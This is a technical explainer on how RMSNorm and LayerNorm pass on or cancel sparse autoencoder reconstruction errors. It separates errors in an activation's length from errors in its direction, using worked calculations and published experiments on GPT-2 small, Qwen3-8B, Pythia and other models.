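Based on this geometry, the error of an SAE with strong shrinkage should do less damage than the random error. At distance 3, any reconstruction shorter than 8.72 turns by less than the random error's 16.7 degrees. If the SAE's error does more damage anyway, the calculation makes the gap harder to explain.

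### Uneven shrinkage survives

Lei also proves a bound that applies to the uneven shrinkage an L1 penalty causes. Suppose each coordinate of $x$ is off by its own factor $c_i \ge 0$. Take the mean $\bar c$ and the standard deviation $s_c$ of these factors, weighting each coordinate by its share of the squared length of $x$. Then

$$\frac{E}{\sqrt d} \le \frac{s_c}{\bar c}.$$

When all the factors are equal, their standard deviation is zero and so is the error. RMSNorm without gain works the same way in any set of perpendicular axes, so the bound also covers orthogonal features.

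In the earlier example, a penalty with $\lambda = 2$ turned strengths of (10, 2) into (9, 1), which scaled the two features by factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The features hold about 96% and 4% of the squared length. Weighted by these shares, the factors have a mean of 0.885 and a standard deviation of 0.077. The bound is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 8.7% of the normalised vector's length. The exact error, from the turn of 5 degrees, also rounds to 8.7%.

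### Small errors and the Jacobian

For small errors, the layer's derivative gives a simpler description. Write $e = \hat{x}-x$ for the error and $u = x/\|x\|$ for the direction of $x$. Adding $e$ changes the length of $x$ by approximately $u\cdot e$, the component of $e$ along $x$. Differentiating $\sqrt d\,x/\|x\|$ with this in mind gives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x+e)-\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\,\big(I-uu^{\top}\big)\,e .$$

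Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, and Lei both derive this matrix, the Jacobian of RMSNorm. The factor $I-uu^{\top}$ removes the component of the error along $x$ and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. The factor $\sqrt d/\|x\|$, which is larger when $x$ is shorter, then scales the remaining error.

The deletion affects only one direction out of $d$, so it does little to an error that isn't concentrated in that direction. In Everett's experiments on untrained networks of width 256, the deletion accounted for a loss of at most 0.4% of the gradient's independent directions, or about one in 256.

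The Jacobian approximation is less reliable for errors as large as those of SAEs. Lei gives an upper bound on what it leaves out, as a share of the length of the normalised vector. The bound is 0.8% for an error 5% as long as $x$ and 3.7% for an error of 10%. For an error of 30%, as in the table, it is 55%, which is more than the error itself. Lei notes that the bound isn't tight, but the approximation still puts the random error and the optimally scaled SAE error in the wrong order.

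The SAE error has a component of 2.86 orthogonal to $x$, slightly less than the random error's 3, so the Jacobian predicts a squared post-normalisation error about 9% smaller than the random error's. The exact value is 9% larger, because the SAE error also has a component of 0.9 pointing back along $x$, which the Jacobian discards. That component reduces the length along $x$ from 10 to 9.1, so the orthogonal component of 2.86 rotates the vector through a larger angle than the random error does. The Jacobian shows which error directions a normalisation layer passes on, but comparing SAE errors with random errors requires the exact angle.

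### LayerNorm removes the mean as well

Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$, the vector whose entries are all 1, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains. LayerNorm then treats the centred vector as RMSNorm would, so every formula above still holds if the centred vectors take the place of $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and $t$ is the angle between them. With $P = I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$ for the projection and $c = Px/\|Px\|$ for the direction of the centred vector, the Jacobian is

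$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\|Px\|}\,\big(I-cc^{\top}\big)\,P .$$

LayerNorm thus removes errors in two directions. One is the direction of the centred vector, and the other is $\mathbf 1$.

Adding 2 to every entry of the earlier vector (9, 3, 3, 1) gives (11, 5, 5, 3), which is a distance of 4 from the original. The deviations from the mean are still 5, −1, −1 and −3, so LayerNorm removes this error completely. RMSNorm doesn't, because the vector has turned by 10.3 degrees.

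Centring can also increase the effect of other errors. It shortens the vector $x = (9, 3, 3, 1)$ from length 10 to length 6. An error of length 1 that is orthogonal to both $x$ and $\mathbf 1$ therefore turns the vector by 9.5 degrees under LayerNorm, compared with 5.7 degrees under RMSNorm. The two angles are equal when the entries of $x$ already average zero.

Both layers remove an error that changes only the stream's length. To explain some weaker results on LayerNorm models, Naihin and Stambler suggest that the mean may carry information about the stream's length into the sublayer, though they say this is untested. This can't be right for changes in length alone, because LayerNorm cancels any factor that multiplies every component of the stream.

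### Gains and epsilon

In a trained model the layer also multiplies each coordinate by its gain. The LayerNorm bias is the same for the original and the reconstruction, so it cancels. For RMSNorm the post-normalisation error becomes

$$E_g = \sqrt d\,\left\|\,g\odot\left(\frac{\hat{x}}{\|\hat{x}\|}-\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right)\right\| .$$

A pure length error still disappears, because the difference inside the brackets is still zero. But the gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes, so two rotations by the same angle can produce errors of different sizes. The error lies between $2\sqrt d\sin(t/2)$ times the smallest absolute gain and the same quantity times the largest.

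When $\epsilon$ is included, a small part of the length error remains after normalisation. A small length error is multiplied by $\epsilon/(\tfrac1d\|x\|^2+\epsilon)$ relative to an orthogonal error of the same size. This factor is about 0.004% for an activation of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. It becomes appreciable only when the mean square of the activation's entries is nearly as small as $\epsilon$.

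*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) combines the gain and $\epsilon$ in one bound. RMSNorm can enlarge a small error by at most

$$\frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\|x\|^2+\epsilon}} .$$

An error can therefore come out large because the denominator is small or the gain is large. The bound does not cover a third case, in which a large error changes the denominator.

### The same error on a shorter activation

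An error of length 3 orthogonal to the activation turns it by 1.7 degrees if the activation has length 100, 16.7 degrees if it has length 10, and 31 degrees if it has length 5. The squared error in the SAE's loss is 9 in all three cases, so training puts no extra weight on reconstructing short activations accurately.

Activation lengths differ widely between models and layers. Naihin and Stambler report average lengths of roughly 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B and 407 at layer 27, but only 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. Everett shows that part of the growth with depth is present before training. Each block of a pre-norm network adds an output of roughly fixed size that is nearly orthogonal to the residual stream, so the length grows with the square root of the number of blocks. SAEs trained on longer activations usually make longer errors, which offsets much of the difference between layers. Differences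 between tokens within a layer are more of a problem, because the same dictionary has to reconstruct all of their activations.

*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) sends training gradients through the same Jacobian. It caps the factor $1/\mathrm{RMS}$ because some inputs to the normalisation layers are unusually small, such as those for the start-of-text token in certain layers of OLMo-2. In the forward pass, the normalisation layer would amplify an SAE error on such a token in the same way.

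### An error on a coordinate with a large gain

For small errors orthogonal to $x$, the layer multiplies the error in each coordinate by that coordinate's gain. An error in a coordinate with a gain of 4 therefore comes out sixteen times as large as an equal error in one with a gain of 0.25.

Trained gains can be very uneven. In every language model tested in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), a few coordinates became much larger than the rest across many tokens, and this first happened after the first normalisation layer. The paper traces these large coordinates to the learned gains. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that gains can also be very small. In a model where coordinate 304 is very large for all tokens, the gain on that coordinate falls as low as 0.004.

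A large gain doesn't guarantee a large effect on the sublayer's output, because the next matrix may have small weights for that coordinate. Doubling the gain and halving those weights would change $E_g$ but leave the output the same. $E_g$ therefore measures the size of the error at one point in the computation, not its effect on the output.

### Underestimating a dominant coordinate

When one coordinate supplies most of a vector's length, an error in that coordinate can cause large errors in all the others after normalisation. Suppose this coordinate is 100 and the others together have length 10, so the whole vector has length 100.5. If the SAE reconstructs the large coordinate as 50 and the others exactly, the length falls to 51.0. The layer then divides every coordinate by a proportionally smaller number, so the others come out 1.97 times too large.

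For a dominant coordinate of size $A$ reconstructed as $A'$, beside a remainder of length $R$, the factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A^2+R^2}{A'^2+R^2}} .$$

If the SAE misses the large coordinate altogether, the remainder grows tenfold. If the SAE doubles it to 200, the remainder shrinks by half.

Before normalisation, all of the error is in the large coordinate. Afterwards, that coordinate accounts for only about 2% of the squared error. In units of $\sqrt d$, its normalised value falls only from 0.995 to 0.981, while the length of the remainder rises from 0.100 to 0.196. A tiny gain on the large coordinate, like the 0.004 on coordinate 304, would suppress the error left in that coordinate but would not shrink the enlarged remainder.

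Halving the entire vector would have produced a slightly larger error, 50.2 instead of 50, but the layer would have removed it. The output depends on the ratio between the large and small coordinates, so when the large one is inaccurate, reconstructing the small ones accurately can make the output less accurate.

Researchers have seen this rescaling in real models. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) erased the dominant coordinates of selected tokens in video-generating transformers, which strengthened the contributions of the attention layers and MLPs. Amplifying those coordinates weakened the contributions. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that models use this effect. It added learned multipliers before the RMSNorm so that the model could adjust the divisor without huge activations. The largest activation then fell from 2,800 to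 640, and the loss improved by 0.003.

A reconstruction doesn't need a dominant coordinate to lower the divisor. Omitting any component that points roughly along the stream shortens the total and scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by replacing the output of a single attention head with its output on unrelated text. For a head whose output goes directly to the final normalisation, the change in the logit of the correct token is

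$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D ,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the replacement, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own contribution. If the logit is 15, the head loses a contribution of 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The normalisation layer has made up for more than half of the loss.

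Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. When they replaced the head's output with unrelated output, the divisor fell for 91% of these tokens, and when they replaced it with zeros, the divisor fell for all of them. They estimate that the smaller divisor could account for perhaps 30% of the compensation after a head is removed, across the models they studied. An SAE that misses a feature aligned with the rest of the stream should lower the divisor in the same way. This would enlarge the remaining features, which would partly hide the loss in the correct token's logit.

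## Experiments that separate length from direction

A normalisation layer removes an error in an activation's length but not an error in its direction. However, a spliced reconstruction also stays in the residual stream unnormalised, and every later block adds its output to it, so a wrong length could still cause errors in later layers. Several researchers have tested this by giving a model activations with only the length or only the direction wrong and comparing its predictions.

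### Six substitutions in GPT-2 small

The fullest test on an actual SAE is in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, by Wes Gurnee (posting as wesg, 2024). Gurnee used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with LayerNorm, and Joseph Bloom's L1-trained residual-stream SAEs, each with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. He ran about 2 million tokens through the model in 128-token passages. At one layer at a time, he replaced the activation at every position and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions.

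He compared the SAE's reconstruction with five other replacements. The equal-distance random substitution is a random point exactly as far from the original $x$ as the reconstruction is. The two equal-cosine random substitutions are random vectors at the same angle to $x$ as the reconstruction, one with the original's length and one with the reconstruction's. The last two replacements, which involve no randomness, are the original vector rescaled to the reconstruction's length and the reconstruction rescaled to the original's length.

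| Replacement | Direction | Length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | SAE's | SAE's | High |
| Reconstruction, length restored | SAE's | Original | Slightly higher |
| Equal-distance random | Random turn | Whatever results | Much lower |
| Equal-cosine random | Random turn, SAE's angle | Original | Much lower |
| Equal-cosine random | Random turn, SAE's angle | SAE's | Much lower |
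| Original with the SAE's length | Original | SAE's | Almost zero |

Depending on the layer, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the equal-distance random substitution and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the reconstruction, so a few extreme tokens can't explain the higher average.

Shortening an activation to the length of its SAE reconstruction, while keeping its direction the same, barely changed GPT-2 small's predictions, even though the shortened activation passed through all the remaining blocks.

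One equal-cosine substitution used a random vector with the same length as the SAE reconstruction and the same angle to $x$. By the law of cosines, this vector is also the same distance from $x$. Its post-normalisation error is the same too, apart from the effects of LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction. It still did about as little damage as the other random vectors, so the KL gap must come from which way the reconstruction turns from $x$, not how far it turns. The single-layer calculation supports this conclusion, since at ordinary error levels it could explain a difference of 9% to 21% but not a factor of two or more.

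The size of the gap depends on which random errors are used as the baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites follow-up work in which the gap disappeared with a different baseline. The result for length doesn't use a random baseline, so this choice doesn't affect it.

### Why restoring the length did not help

When Gurnee stretched the SAE's too-short outputs to the length of the original activations, the KL divergence got slightly worse. He attributes this to the stretched vectors' larger squared error.

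A stretched vector can indeed lie further from the original. Suppose the reconstruction makes an angle $t$ with $x$ and has length $r$. Its squared distance from $x$ is

$$r^2 - 2r\,\|x\|\cos t + \|x\|^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $r = \|x\|\cos t$ and rises equally on both sides of that value. Stretching a short reconstruction to length $\|x\|$ therefore increases the squared error whenever

$$r > \|x\|\,(2\cos t - 1).$$

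When a reconstruction points 17.5 degrees away from the original, stretching it to the original's length increases the squared error if it started above 91% of that length, and reduces it if it started below. Stretching increased the squared error in GPT-2 small, so the SAEs' reconstructions were probably not very short for their angle from the original.

This doesn't yet explain the higher KL divergence. Stretching leaves the angle unchanged, so the next normalisation layer removes the added squared error. If the extra error affects the output, it must do so later, when the blocks add their outputs to the stream and a longer vector in the wrong direction makes up a larger share of the total.

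A simple case shows the size of this effect. Let $x$ have length 10, and let its reconstruction point 17.5 degrees away from it, with length 9.54, which minimises the squared error at that angle. Suppose the later blocks then add a correct vector of length 10, orthogonal to both $x$ and the reconstruction. This assumption favours the reconstruction, because those blocks read a wrong input and would make errors of their own.

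| Length of the reconstruction | Squared error before the addition | Turn of the total after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 11.4 | 13.2° |
| 9.54 (best) | 9.0 | 12.25° |
| 10.00 (restored) | 9.2 | 12.32° |

In this case, the length that minimises the squared error also gives the total its most accurate direction, whatever the size of the addition. This is a possible mechanism for Gurnee's explanation. Restoring the length from 9.54 to 10 raises the squared post-normalisation error of the total by 1.2%, which is consistent with a result that was only slightly worse. For the reconstruction of length 8, restoring the length would lower this error by 13%. Length correction might therefore help an SAE with severe shrinkage a little, but none of the changes calculated here is close to a factor of two.

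Gurnee concludes that shrinkage does not cause the KL gap. His experiment supports only the narrower claim that the reconstruction's short length does not cause it. Both length substitutions multiply the whole vector by one number, so they cannot undo the change in direction that uneven shrinkage causes.

### Why rescaling each feature does help

Wright and Sharkey (2024) appear to have found that length does matter. In *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, they closed 16% of their perplexity gap by giving each feature its own multiplier.

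But separate multipliers also change the direction. In the earlier example, multiplying the shrunken strengths (9, 1) by 1.11 and 2 restores (10, 2), which no common factor can do. If the penalty had shortened every feature by the same proportion, a single factor would have been enough, and it would have had the same effect as Gurnee's length correction. The trained multipliers were larger for weak features than for strong ones, so much of the improvement probably came from a better direction.

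Wright and Sharkey got a larger gain by also training the decoder, which fits this reading. The feature directions moved only modestly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 (an angle of about 11 degrees) between old and new.

The 16% gain also looks smaller when measured in loss. Based on the published averages, perplexity is about 40 for the untouched model and 80 with an SAE spliced in. Closing 16% of that gap brings perplexity down to about 74. Since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, this closes roughly 12% of the gap in loss.

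Some of that 12% could still come from length, because later blocks add their outputs to the reconstruction, and some of its missing length would then affect the model's output. The two experiments also used different models and different measures of damage, and Gurnee's SAEs had twelve times as many features. A cleaner comparison would take one SAE, apply the best single factor to its reconstructions, then apply separate multipliers, and measure the loss after each step. Any further improvement from the second step would come from correcting direction.

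### Errors at a single token

Gurnee also considered whether the KL gap might arise because an SAE makes similar errors at different positions. When an experimenter replaces the activations at every position, an attention layer averages over many errors at once. Random errors partly cancel in this average because they are independent, but errors that repeat across positions, such as those from an SAE always missing the same feature, do not. An even average over 16 positions shortens independent errors to a quarter of their length but leaves identical errors at full length. The SAE's errors could therefore look worse than random ones even if they are no worse individually.

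To test this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32 and measured the KL divergence there and at later tokens, averaged over 16,000 passages. All the divergences were lower than before, as expected when only one vector is wrong. But the reconstruction still produced more than twice the divergence of the equal-distance random substitution at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 for the layer 11 SAE. The gap therefore occurs even without correlated errors across positions, though such errors may add to it.

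The damage varies widely between tokens. For single tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 equal-distance random substitutions in the layer 6 stream and compared their KL divergences with that of the SAE's reconstruction. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random substitution, but many others were well above the range of the random draws. An SAE that averages three times the damage of the random baseline may therefore be harmless on one token and very misleading on another.

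The gap was larger where the reconstruction had a lower cosine similarity to the original, and it varied with position in the passage. It was weakly related to the number of active features and unrelated to token frequency. The best predictor was the gap at the same token in other layers. Since each layer has its own SAE, this suggests that some tokens in some contexts are hard for SAEs in general. The twenty token types with the largest gaps in layer 6 had no obvious theme, and the same type could have a large gap in one passage and a small one in another.

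Gurnee asked others to repeat the experiment on their own models, partly because GPT-2 might be unusual. He found a smaller gap for SAEs on GPT-2's attention outputs, and length accounted for more of it. Logan Riggs tried a partial replication in a comment on the post, but it covered only attention and MLP outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the length-only and length-restored substitutions with SAEs for a model from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence comes from experiments that change length and direction without using an SAE.

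### Swapping lengths and directions in Qwen3-8B

Naihin and Stambler took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B, which uses RMSNorm. They replaced only the direction or only the length of one token's activation with the other token's. Swapping directions caused between 87 and 2,560 times as much KL divergence as swapping lengths, and the ratio grew with depth. Their main figure is 219, presumably for the middle of the three layers.

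A milder comparison on single tokens either replaced the direction with a random one at fixed length, or multiplied the length by a factor between 0.5 and 5 at fixed direction. Changing the direction caused 2.2 times as much KL divergence as changing the length at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. A third comparison at layer 18 gave a ratio of about 10. The same layer of the same model has therefore produced ratios of 3.5, about 10 and probably 219.

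The ratios differ because the two changes need not be equally large. Suppose two tokens have lengths of 10 and 11 and their directions are 60 degrees apart. Swapping lengths moves the first activation by 1, whereas swapping directions moves it by 10. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the ratio would be 100 even in a model that was equally sensitive to both kinds of error. The figure of 219 therefore depends as much on how similar the lengths of two random tokens are as on what the model uses.

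In the scaling test, the changes in length were much bigger. A random direction is almost orthogonal to the original, so replacing the direction of an activation of length 10 moves it by about 14. Multiplying its length by 5 moves it by 40. The changes in length did less damage even though some were nearly three times as large as the changes in direction. That makes the low ratios better evidence than the high ones. The replacement directions also differed between the tests. Another token's direction carries content the model can act on, while a random direction may carry very little.

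Even under RMSNorm, changing an activation's length can alter the predictions, because later blocks add to the rescaled stream. If an activation is five times too long, each later addition has only about a fifth of its normal influence on the direction of the total. Naihin and Stambler use this to explain why the swap ratio grows with depth, since fewer blocks remain near the end of the model through which length could affect direction.

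Both tests differ considerably from an SAE's error. A usable SAE rotates an activation by perhaps 15 to 30 degrees and shortens it by about 5% to 15%, while these experiments replaced whole directions and sometimes made lengths several times larger. They show that Qwen3-8B depends much more on direction than on length, but we can't use them to work out what share of a particular SAE's damage comes from its length error.

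### Equal distances in Pythia, OPT and TinyLlama

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made the two changes equally large. To move an activation $h$ by a distance $\delta$, they either rescaled it or rotated it towards a random orthogonal direction:

$$h' = \Big(1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\|h\|}\Big)h \qquad\text{or a rotation by}\qquad \theta = \arccos\Big(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\Big).$$

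In the first case, they chose at random between lengthening and shortening. They applied the change at every position and at each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a LayerNorm model whose activations at those layers have lengths of about 15 to 25. They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia, on which the undisturbed model had a loss of 4.1.

| Distance moved at each layer | Rise in loss from length | Rise in loss from direction | Ratio |
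|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Changing an activation's direction always raised the loss more than changing its length by the same distance, but the ratio between the two increases fell from 43 to 1.4 as the changes grew. One reason is that the loss from rotation has little room left to rise. At a distance of 10, the rotated model's total loss is 11.2, already worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. The ratios in the last two rows therefore mean little. The ratio is 5.4 at a distance of 5, which turns an activation of length 20 by 14 degrees, roughly like an SAE error.

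At that distance, length errors did substantial damage, raising the loss by 0.7. Gurnee changed the length only once, at one layer, whereas here it changed by a quarter at each of eight successive layers, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Vardhan and Teja also restored the correct LayerNorm outputs in all eight layers, so that the attention layers and MLPs there received their normal inputs. This removed only 30% of the damage from length errors. The sublayers' outputs were then correct, but the model was still adding them to a stream that was too long or too short. The remaining 70% must come from those wrong proportions, the same effect that makes a stretched reconstruction slightly worse.

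The pattern held in two other LayerNorm models. At a distance of 2, the ratio was 57 in Pythia-1.4B and 33 in Meta's OPT-1.3B. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models, because the ratio was higher in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-410M, but they caution that they compared only two sizes. The difference could also arise if the larger model's activations are longer. The same distance would then be a smaller relative change, and smaller changes gave higher ratios in Pythia-410M.

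Length errors did more harm than rotations on a test of subject-verb agreement. Vardhan and Teja gave Pythia-410M 200 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, and counted how often the model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy was 89.5% with no errors added. At a distance of 5, length errors lowered it by 20 percentage points and rotations by less than 2. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation they found was 0.14, which accounts for only 2% of the variation in length. The random choice between lengthening and shortening may also have contributed to the drop. If the two sentences of a pair received different choices, the test compared two probabilities that had been distorted in different ways, a problem that an average loss would hide.

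TinyLlama-1.1B, the only RMSNorm model Vardhan and Teja tested, reversed their main result. Small length errors did about five times as much damage there as rotations of the same size. They think the type of normalisation is the likely reason. But RMSNorm alone can't explain the reversal, because it cancels a change of length just as LayerNorm does, and Qwen3-8B, which also uses RMSNorm, reacts far more strongly to changes of direction than of length.

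The size of the activations could explain the reversal. A distance of 2 is 10% of an activation of length 20, but about 32% of one of length 6.3, the average at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, another RMSNorm model. If TinyLlama's activations are similarly short or shorter, subtracting a fixed distance could remove most of a vector's length, and later additions would outweigh what is left. For any activation shorter than $\delta$, the formula gives a negative factor, which flips the vector, so a change meant to affect only length causes the largest possible error in direction. Rerunning the test with $\delta$ set to a fixed percentage of each activation's length would show whether this happened.

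## Where an error in length still reaches the output

Although the stream's length doesn't affect the output of a single sublayer, it does affect the output of the whole model, because every later block adds a vector of ordinary length to a stream that is still too short. If the SAE sits on the output of a single sublayer, its length error affects the logits even more directly. The worked examples below are again calculations, not measurements on a model.

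### Later additions to a short stream

Suppose a reconstruction has the right direction but length 9 instead of 10. The next sublayer normalises it and produces the correct output, which the block then adds to the shortened stream. If this output has length 5 and is orthogonal to the stream, the total lies $\arctan(5/9) = 29.1°$ from the stream's direction instead of the correct $\arctan(5/10) = 26.6°$. The following normalisation can't correct this 2.5-degree error in direction.

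More generally, let a splice multiply the stream's length by $s$, and let the later additions be orthogonal to the stream, with a combined length of $p$ times its correct length. Then

$$\tan(\text{turn}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{s+p^2}.$$

| Combined length of later additions | Turn of the total when a stream of length 10 shrinks to 9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 2.5 | 1.5° |
| 5 | 2.5° |
| 10 | 3.0° |
| 20 | 2.3° |
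| 50 | 1.1° |

The turn is largest when the additions are about as long as the stream. When one is much longer than the other, it mostly determines the direction of the total, so an error in the stream's length has little effect. The turn can exceed 3 degrees if later blocks also cancel part of the stream. For example, if the addition removes half of the stream's correct length and adds a length of 5 at right angles, the total turns by 6.3 degrees.

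These errors are small for an SAE. A turn of 2.5 degrees produces about 2% of the squared post-normalisation error that a turn of 17.5 degrees does, which fits Gurnee's finding that an error in length alone gives a KL divergence near zero.

In a simple model, the depth at which the stream is shortened hardly affects how far its final direction turns, except in the last few blocks. The model follows Everett's untrained networks, where each block adds an output of roughly fixed size, nearly orthogonal to the stream. With 36 such blocks, the number in Qwen3-8B, a 10% shortening turns the final stream by 2.5 degrees if it happens after block 9, by 3.0 degrees after block 18 and by 2.7 degrees after block 27. Naihin and Stambler suggested that length matters less in deep layers because fewer blocks remain through which it could affect direction. In this model, any such decline before the last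 few blocks would have to come from there being fewer sublayers left to process the turned stream.

In a trained model, the sum of what later layers add to the stream can be much longer than the original vector. The average length of Qwen3-8B's stream rises from 58 at layer 9 to 407 at layer 27. If the additions are orthogonal to the layer-9 vector, shortening that vector by 10% turns the stream by only 0.8 degrees at layer 27, down from the 3-degree peak in between.

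An SAE's decoder bias can also turn an error in length into an error in direction. If an SAE underestimates every feature by the same proportion, its reconstruction moves towards $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is usually not the origin. For example, if an activation is the sum of a bias of length 6 and an orthogonal feature part of length 8, shrinking the feature part by 10% shortens the whole vector from 10 to 9.4 and turns it by 2.9 degrees. Shrinking all features equally therefore preserves the direction only when the decoder bias is zero or points along the activation.

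Nothing more is added to the stream after the last block. If an SAE there reconstructs a vector with the right direction but the wrong length, the final normalisation therefore removes the whole error, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$.

### Errors in the output of one sublayer

In an ordinary pre-norm model, the block adds the reconstruction of an attention or MLP output to the stream without normalising it first. If the stream has length 10 and an orthogonal output has length 5, shortening the output to 4.5 turns their sum by 2.3 degrees. Shortening the stream by 10% would turn the sum about as much, but the error in the output takes effect sooner because the next sublayer receives the turned vector.

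The next normalisation removes only the part of the error that lies along the total. For a small length error, that part is $\cos^2\phi$ of the squared error, where $\phi$ is the angle between the sublayer's output and the total. In the example, $\cos\phi$ is 0.45, so normalisation removes about 20%. An error of the same size at right angles to both the stream and the output turns the total by 2.6 degrees. After normalisation, the squared error from the length error is about 83% of that from the sideways error. For an SAE on the stream itself, normalisation at the next sublayer removes a length error entirely.

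Gurnee's results on attention SAEs agree with this calculation. He repeated his substitutions with SAEs that reconstruct the concatenated outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, before the attention layer's final matrix. Because that matrix is linear, a 10% shorter input gives a 10% shorter output, apart from a constant bias. The reconstructions caused 0.9 to 1.7 times as much KL divergence as random substitutions at the same distance from the original activation, compared with 2.2 to 4.5 times for the residual-stream SAEs. The change in length accounted for a larger fraction of the difference between reconstructions and random substitutions than it did for the residual-stream SAEs, although this varied by layer.

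Gurnee expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's output changes much less than replacing the sum of all previous outputs. That explains why the absolute damage is smaller, but it doesn't fully explain why the ratio to the random baseline is smaller too, since the random substitution also replaces only one layer's output. If both kinds of damage grew with the square of the error, the ratio would be the same for errors of every size.

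The first attention layer may also be a special case. In a comment on Gurnee's post, Logan Riggs reported a KL divergence of about 2.6 for random changes of direction at that layer, against 0.46 for his SAE's reconstruction. He found this layer of GPT-2 far less robust to random changes than the others he tried, and thought his result differed from Gurnee's because his random vectors had low cosine similarity. Before the first attention layer, the residual stream contains only the embeddings, so that layer's output may also make up an unusually large share of the total.

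### Models that normalise a sublayer's output

Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{out}}\big(\mathrm{Sublayer}(\mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{in}}(x))\big).$$

The effect of a length error now depends on whether the SAE reconstructs the output before or after $\mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{out}}$. If it reconstructs the raw output, the normalisation restores the length before the result is added to the residual stream. If it reconstructs the normalised output, a reconstruction that is too short is added without correction and changes the direction of the sum, as in an ordinary pre-norm model.

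Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 that Google DeepMind released in 2024, has SAEs both before and after the output normalisation. Its attention SAEs reconstruct the concatenated head outputs, before the final attention matrix and the normalisation. Its MLP SAEs reconstruct the MLP output after normalisation. The same 10% shortening is therefore harmless in an attention SAE but changes the direction of the residual stream in an MLP SAE. Comparing loss between the two sites partly measures the effect of where the SAEs sit relative to the normalisation.

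The output normalisation does not remove an error that changes the direction of the attention output. Like any normalisation layer, it also enlarges the error when the raw output is short.

Both kinds of model leave the stream unnormalised between blocks, so later additions to it affect a residual-stream SAE for Gemma 2 just as they affect one for GPT-2.

### The final normalisation sets the model's confidence

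The unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits, receives the stream after the final normalisation. Some directions in the stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, but they still contribute to the stream's length, so they change the divisor and therefore every logit.

Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 10, and an orthogonal part that the unembedding almost cancels has length 5, so the whole stream has length 11.2. If an SAE reconstructs the first part perfectly and omits the second, the length falls to 10, and every logit grows by 12%. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the top token rises from 67% to 70%. The order of the tokens doesn't change.

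The omission turns the stream by 26.6 degrees, more than a typical SAE error does, but the KL divergence in this example is only 0.003. The angle can therefore greatly overstate the damage at the end of the model. The same error could do much more damage earlier in the model, because attention layers and MLPs may use directions that the unembedding doesn't.

Language models appear to use these directions to control their confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which are neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. They ranked the directions of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the unembedding passes them on. The strength dropped to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions hardly affect the logits.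 Entropy neurons write almost entirely to the subspace these directions span.

Stolfo and colleagues tested how such neurons affect the predictions by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It greatly reduced the effect for the six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction, which shows that most of their influence passes through the divisor.

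When GPT-2 small processes a 100-token passage twice in a row, it becomes very confident during the second copy. Limiting one entropy neuron to its average activation from the first copy lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron normally reduces the model's confidence, which limits the harm from confident mistakes. An SAE that loses the neuron's contribution would make the model overconfident in such passages, even if it reconstructed everything that directly affects the logits.

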